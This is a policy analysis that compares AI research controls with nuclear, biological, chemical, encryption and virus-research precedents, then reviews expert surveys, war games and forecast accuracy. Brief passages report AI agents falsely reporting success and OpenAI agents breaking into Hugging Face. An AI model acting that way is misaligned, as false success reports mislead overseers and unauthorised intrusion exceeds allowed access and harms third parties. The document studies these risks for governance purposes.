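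In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear facilities. Supplier countries coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975 and has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test.

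It is much harder to show that the treaty caused this restraint. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link. The study it considers most advanced, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with similar non-members and estimated that a member had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for a non-member. But countries that never wanted a bomb had little reason not to join, and governments that do want one hide it, so no comparison can fully correct for differences in intent. The effect of voluntary limits on AI research would be similarly hard to measure, because the developers that sign up may be the ones that would have held back anyway.

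The evidence on exports is somewhat clearer. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied "sensitive assistance" between 1945 and 2000, which he defines as help designing nuclear weapons, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that could produce it. In any given year, a state that had received such assistance was about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as a similar state that had not. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, recipients were 4.4 times as likely to acquire them as non-recipients, though the standard error implies a range from about 1.1 to 17.

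Domestic industry raised the chance even more, by about thirtyfold. Of the nine countries that acquired the bomb in that period, six did so without sensitive assistance. Refusing to help therefore seems to hinder weaker states a good deal and industrial powers much less. Chip controls probably work similarly, since a state with its own chip factories has an alternative to imports.

### Why many bomb projects failed

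Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that all seven countries that started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years. He attributes part of the slowdown to export controls and inspections, but these became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began.

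Hymans mainly blames bad management. In 1987, the head of Iraq's programme asked a scientist how long his team needed to get a centrifuge working, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one out of fear, and he was given 45 days. The centrifuge's rotor cracked on its first test run.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is even more sceptical of technology controls. He concludes that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that his study of 21 centrifuge programmes showed that the technological barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty is running a research and development programme, and Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this.

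Automated research could remove much of that difficulty. AI agents don't need professional autonomy, and a dictator can't frighten them into cynicism, although they sometimes falsely report success. A badly run state could still waste its chips, but it would need far fewer willing scientists. Similar controls may therefore gain less time against a motivated actor with capable AI than the long delays in recent nuclear projects suggest.

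### What Khan's customers bought

Abdul Qadeer Khan built a purchasing network for Pakistan's centrifuge programme in the 1970s, then used it to sell nuclear technology to other countries. His own purchases had met little resistance. A study reviewed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes this to weak export controls and to suppliers' assumption that someone else would sell if they refused. One of Khan's main suppliers claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies.

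RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), from a British defence think tank, describes what three of his customers received.

| Customer | What it received | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuge drawings and samples, late 1980s | At least ten centrifuge models by 2023 |
| North Korea | About two dozen centrifuges, around 2000 | About 2,000 machines, apparently working, by 2010 |
| Libya | Technology for a 10,000-centrifuge plant, uranium gas and a weapon design | Much of it barely unpacked when Libya gave up in 2003 |

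Of the three countries, Libya achieved the least, even though it bought the most from Khan. Iran and North Korea were able to learn from what he sold them, but his contribution to their success is uncertain because they also bought components elsewhere. Algorithmic secrets are like the drawings Iran bought, in that they are valuable only to someone able to develop them.

In October 2003, American and Italian authorities removed five containers of centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. They knew which containers to take because Western intelligence had informants inside the network supplying the parts. The seizure strengthened the American and British position in negotiations with Libya, which publicly gave up its weapons programmes two months later.

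SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* describes every known case of a country diverting imported civilian technology to weapons as a failure of export control. That description is fair, but a list of these cases can't include buyers who gave up because they couldn't get parts. Studies of chip smuggling have the same limitation.

### Inspectors who saw only declared sites

Before 1991, the IAEA mainly checked that declared nuclear sites were being used as their owners said. Iraq, a treaty member, hid a large weapons programme elsewhere. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency also began looking for undeclared sites and material. In 1997, it approved the Additional Protocol, which strengthened its inspections. By the time of the CSIS article, 133 countries had concluded the agreement. Suppliers also responded, and the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export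 Controls* describes their 1992 rules on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and a later rule for unlisted goods that a buyer might use in a nuclear explosive.

The IAEA still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, and a reactor is much more conspicuous than a container with 100 chips. An AI treaty that relied on inspecting declared data centres would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

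### Treaties on biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while greatly expanding its own biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls that programme by far the largest ever. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked under civilian cover. Outsiders learned the full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

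When America and Britain formally protested in May 1990, the Soviet government sent a false reply. A deputy foreign minister told the official who brought him the text, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

A closed state kept this very large secret for well over a decade, which is a reason not to rely too much on whistleblowers. If each civilian site had only 100 staff, about 5,000 people worked at them. At the 1 per cent yearly chance of reporting used in the earlier example, about 50 of them would have come forward every year. The secret may have held because many staff did not know what their work was for, and because a police state could punish those who talked.

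The lack of verification also meant that the United States could not prove its own compliance. It had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but Soviet officials believed it was continuing in secret. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas argue that this false belief led the Soviets to at least increase anthrax production. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) also emphasises the appeal of new biotechnology such as genetic engineering. An AI company or state that paused without outside verification might likewise fail to convince its rivals, who would then keep going.

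The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger rules. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host can't refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. Yet the treaty organisation's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined, so universal compliance can't explain the lack of challenges. Governments may be reluctant to accuse another state openly, or afraid of a challenge in return. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by relying on routine or randomly chosen inspections, which don't require an accusation.

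### Encryption code

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Exporters needed a licence, and officials readily approved only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers.

Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP reached foreign users soon after its release in 1991. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that the rules reduced their sales without keeping encryption from anyone, and in January 2000 the government lifted most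 of the controls.

The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, argued that the licence requirement restricted his freedom of speech, and a district court agreed. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that the case is not binding precedent, because it ended before the Supreme Court could rule. They expect American courts to protect AI algorithms as speech, but probably not model weights.

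Export controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years, which suited intelligence agencies, but the weak versions did lasting damage to security. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use export-grade keys from the 1990s.

An American ban on publishing weights could fail for similar reasons, since Chinese developers already publish capable models. The encryption case is a better precedent for controls on open-weight models than for protecting weights from theft, because Zimmermann wanted his program to spread, while a company that keeps its weights secret is trying to stop them from spreading.

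### Secrecy by default

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before governments required it. In February 1940, Leo Szilard withheld a paper from publication, and colleagues soon did the same. According to a history of classification cited by Mark and Scher, the most valuable result the physicists withheld was a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. Publishing it might have corrected the mistake of German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

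America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. The law did not stop the Soviet Union, whose spies had already obtained details of the bomb, from testing its own in 1949. It also cut off Britain, which had helped with the wartime project and then had to build a bomb separately. In 1979, the government obtained a court order blocking a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case when a newspaper published similar information.

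No non-state group is publicly known to have acquired a nuclear weapon. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have contributed, but the scarcity of weapons-grade material is at least as good an explanation.

They consider the Act a reasonable model for classifying dangerous AI research, though American courts presume that blocking publication in advance is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Secrecy also worked best in 1940, when few people knew the result and the rival had made an error and did not recheck it. Today, thousands of people know how to train frontier models, and an actor with AI agents could repeat a doubtful experiment many times at little cost.

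### Pauses in virus research

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, for example to learn how it might start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments on making bird flu more transmissible, and they extended it to about a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the American government stopped funding new work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case review.

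The funding pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. Some of the exempted projects were on MERS, where researchers needed a mouse-adapted virus to test vaccines and treatments. The government had evidently drawn the category too broadly, which delayed useful research, and nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident.

The pause withheld public funding, so it did not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories. A similar pause for AI would miss most frontier research, which companies fund themselves. The exemptions also suggest that during any halt to AI research, regulators would soon receive requests to let safety work continue and would have to judge them one by one.

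### How far the analogies hold

AI chips, like nuclear material, are scarce, physical and hard to make. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that verifying a limit on training is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them.

The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb is fairly stable, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year on a low estimate. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one weapon. If that amount also fell threefold each year, less than a kilogram would be enough after three years, and inspectors would have to look for quantities they had previously ignored.

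Weapons-grade uranium also has few civilian uses, so unexplained possession is suspicious in itself. Most of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips do ordinary commercial work, so inspectors would have to examine how owners use them. Chip controls have one advantage, because chips wear out or become obsolete within years, while uranium remains usable indefinitely.

Kemp's history of the centrifuge suggests that controls on chipmaking equipment will weaken, as controls on centrifuges did. A 1960s centrifuge design was good enough to enrich uranium for a bomb, and ordinary manufacturing eventually became capable of building it. Chipmaking is much harder to copy, but if algorithms keep improving, a country might eventually build a dangerous model with chips far behind the leading ones.

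Weights can be copied as easily as encryption code, but a large model needs several specialised chips to run, while PGP ran on a home computer. Weights that a developer tries to keep secret are more like a nuclear weapon design. China gave Pakistan a design in the early 1980s, and about two decades later Khan's network supplied Libya with what was reportedly the same one. Libya could not use it because it never got an enrichment plant working to make the uranium for a bomb. By contrast, someone who received the weights of a capable AI model would need only a few chips to use them.

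## Expert surveys, forecasts and war games

Direct evidence on most of the measures is limited, so governments will have to rely partly on expert judgement. Hundreds of specialists have given interviews, answered surveys, signed a letter or played out AI crises in tabletop exercises. They have commented much more often on how serious the risk is than on which measures would reduce it.

### What AI researchers expect

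For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The questions covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release systems that could do this, and what could be done about the risks.

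Twenty of the 25 interviewees placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. This gives some support to compute controls, but the interviews don't establish how tight the compute limit is, and the economists who have tried to estimate that disagree.

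The researchers were split over red lines, thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, may not match the danger it is meant to indicate, while a vague one is hard to enforce. One participant warned that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Reporting alone does not slow development, which may be part of its appeal to people who work at these companies.

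Many participants expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, because releasing them would help competitors and serving customers takes up chips. If they do, checks on customers' accounts would not affect the most capable systems, and monitoring inside companies would matter more. In the study's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to withhold these systems, but in the detailed results it was half of the 20 who gave a clear view. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort some of the answers into categories and did not measure how often a second human reader would have agreed with the first, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

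Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have watched the progress first-hand, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. Academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk ridicule from colleagues. The sample may also lean towards people who take the idea seriously, since seven participants had published on the subject and ten were recruited through recommendations and professional contacts.

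### Putting numbers on catastrophe

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

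One of the risks was AI with dangerous capabilities, including skill at AI development, weapons design and cyberattacks. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from such AI at 21.5 per cent (95 per cent interval 16.9 to 26.4) if companies and governments continued as they were, and at 12 per cent with "pragmatic" mitigations. The corresponding estimates for races between developers or states were 16.6 and 7 per cent.

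A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert could therefore have counted a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody, so 21.5 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

The survey described the mitigations only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so one expert may have pictured audits and another export controls. This makes the fall to 12 per cent hard to treat as an estimate of what safety measures can achieve, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work. The experts gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, and comparatively little to companies that supply computing power. This is a weak argument against chip controls, because controls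 applied to a supplier can be effective even if the supplier is not to blame for the danger.

The percentages may be too high. Only 163 of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track completed the survey, and other experts nominated themselves. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to complete such a survey or nominate themselves for it. The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most.

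### No survey compares the main measures

No published survey appears to include expert estimates of how long chip controls, access controls, monitoring and use limits would each delay a motivated actor. The surveys that cover specific measures mostly concern good practice at AI companies.

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 92 experts 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 experts replied. On average, respondents agreed with every statement. Outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and safety restrictions on how people use models each had 98 per cent support. Such broad approval can't help a government with a limited budget choose between measures. The statements also assume that the developer wants to behave well.

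The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found general agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Participants wanted different thresholds for different decisions, such as when to examine a system more closely or pause development, and named training compute as one of several possible metrics. They therefore supported compute thresholds as part of a wider set of rules, but this does not imply that they thought a compute threshold would stop a determined developer.

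Experts also disagree about how long chip controls could keep working. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that 46 per cent of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected only a few actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Brandt and Segal think the first group expects progress to keep requiring enormous amounts of compute, and the second expects breakthroughs to make frontier models smaller and cheaper. Chip controls would remain useful for much longer if the first group is right.

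More than 70 per cent of the same experts thought a serious AI accident was the event most likely to change how governments handle AI. A government that waits for such an accident could use only the measures that are ready when it happens.

### The employees' letter

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and, according to Willison (2026), 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

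They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want the government to check that everyone follows the same rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

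Fist and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. They think the first claim has some empirical support. The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete had been doubling roughly every seven months, and Anthropic's models outperformed people at speeding up AI training in a fixed amount of time. The mixed measurements of acceleration from Epoch AI and METR are better evidence on whether AI is speeding up research than on whether full automation is near.

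The second and third claims rest more on argument. Fist and colleagues worry that jumps in hacking ability like the one that came with Claude Mythos could happen every week or even every day, leaving defenders little time to prepare, but nobody can say how likely this is. "Pacing" is also a vague term that covers many policies, some of which would still allow faster progress than today's.

The institute's own 23 recommendations include tighter chip controls, better protection of model weights and research on verification. It chose measures that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be less dangerous than feared. That is sensible under uncertainty, but it doesn't rank the measures by how much risk they would remove.

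Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. That is about 4 per cent of the three companies' combined staff. The rest may have disagreed, not heard about the letter or preferred not to sign in public. Senior people signed at a higher rate, so the letter is better evidence of the views of the companies' leading researchers than of the average employee's.

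Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complains that "emerging risks" in the letter could mean anything from today's security breaches to the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz considers the ambiguity deliberate and justified, because it let more people sign. The ambiguity also makes the number of signatures harder to interpret, since someone who wants a treaty banning superintelligence and someone who only wants better audits could both sign.

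The letter's signatories know things that outsiders don't, but they also have a stake in whether AI development slows. A slowdown could cost employees with shares a lot of money, which makes their support more credible. However, they may share their employers' commercial interest in limits, and the claim that AI will soon do its own research is good advertising for those companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their staff probably took little professional risk by signing.

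Expert opinions on this subject are also less independent than they look. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark both signed the letter and co-wrote the paper with Chan and colleagues, and Pachocki also proposed the limit on perplexity. Krueger, who supervised Field's interviews, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over control of recursive self-improvement to a system that isn't clearly aligned. These people may well be right, but counting each paper, letter and interview as a separate opinion would count some of these people more than once.

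### War games

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of senior American national security officials. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Players discuss an acute crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come, led by someone playing the national security adviser, and then recommend what the government should do (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Girven, who works on the exercises, reports 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which implies about 13 players per run.

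*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) is about a scenario where AI played a part in a biological crisis. Its ideas include monitoring the spread of advanced AI and expanding intelligence and counterintelligence work. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and players gave priority to resilience, such as medical countermeasures. The choice of scenario may explain much of this, because vaccines are more urgent than chip controls once AI has helped to cause a biological emergency.

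In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players compete to develop advanced AI as governments, such as those of America and China, or as developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu. The organisers have seen players negotiate international agreements and then struggle to maintain them. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change a game. These results are consistent with the arguments for protecting model weights and for verifying any agreement to slow down.

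War games can't show how likely people are to steal model weights or break an agreement in the real world. Suppose players stole a rival's weights in 40 of 52 games. That 77 per cent success rate would depend on how hard the designers had made theft, who was playing, and the fact that nobody risked prison or war. If the rules assume that a chip ban delays China by a year, playing the game repeatedly can't test that assumption. Games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. Players might discover that no agency has the legal power to shut down a data centre.

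The AI Futures Project also used war games in preparing *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid automation. Some of the scenario's dates can now be compared with what has happened.

### How good the forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found it was a good rule to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

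Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions were mostly close but far off on hacking tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that *AI 2027* was too optimistic about one coding test.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025, survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
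| Hacking tasks (Cybench), end of 2025, survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), mid-2025, *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026, Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench Pro), end of 2026, Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026, superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
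| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem, survey of AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median answer was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had given only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In 2026, some forecasts failed quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted in January how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year, and by early March the prediction was clearly too low.

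Progress was unusually fast over the 18 months Todd covers, so anyone inclined to expect rapid progress would have scored well. His results therefore don't prove that the boldest forecasters have the best judgement. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on economic output and employment so far. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts on AI risk may be worse at estimating probabilities than people with proven forecasting records. Todd found that AI experts did better than superforecasters, but he scored predictions about the speed of progress, and people who are good at those may not be good at predicting catastrophes.

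The errors are large enough to affect planning. Fist and colleagues cite Altman's statement in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, 29 months later. If Todd's rule held over that long a period, the system would arrive between March 2028 and January 2033. Fist and colleagues also cite a simple METR forecast within that range, in which AI would automate over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. A government that expected the later date might put off work on secure chips for years. Under California's SB 27, independent checks on research compute would begin seven months after OpenAI's target date.

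Todd scored predictions about AI abilities, AI use and company revenue. No one appears to have done the same for predictions about the effects of a chip ban, an account check or a waiting period, so even the best AI forecasters have yet to show that they can predict these effects.
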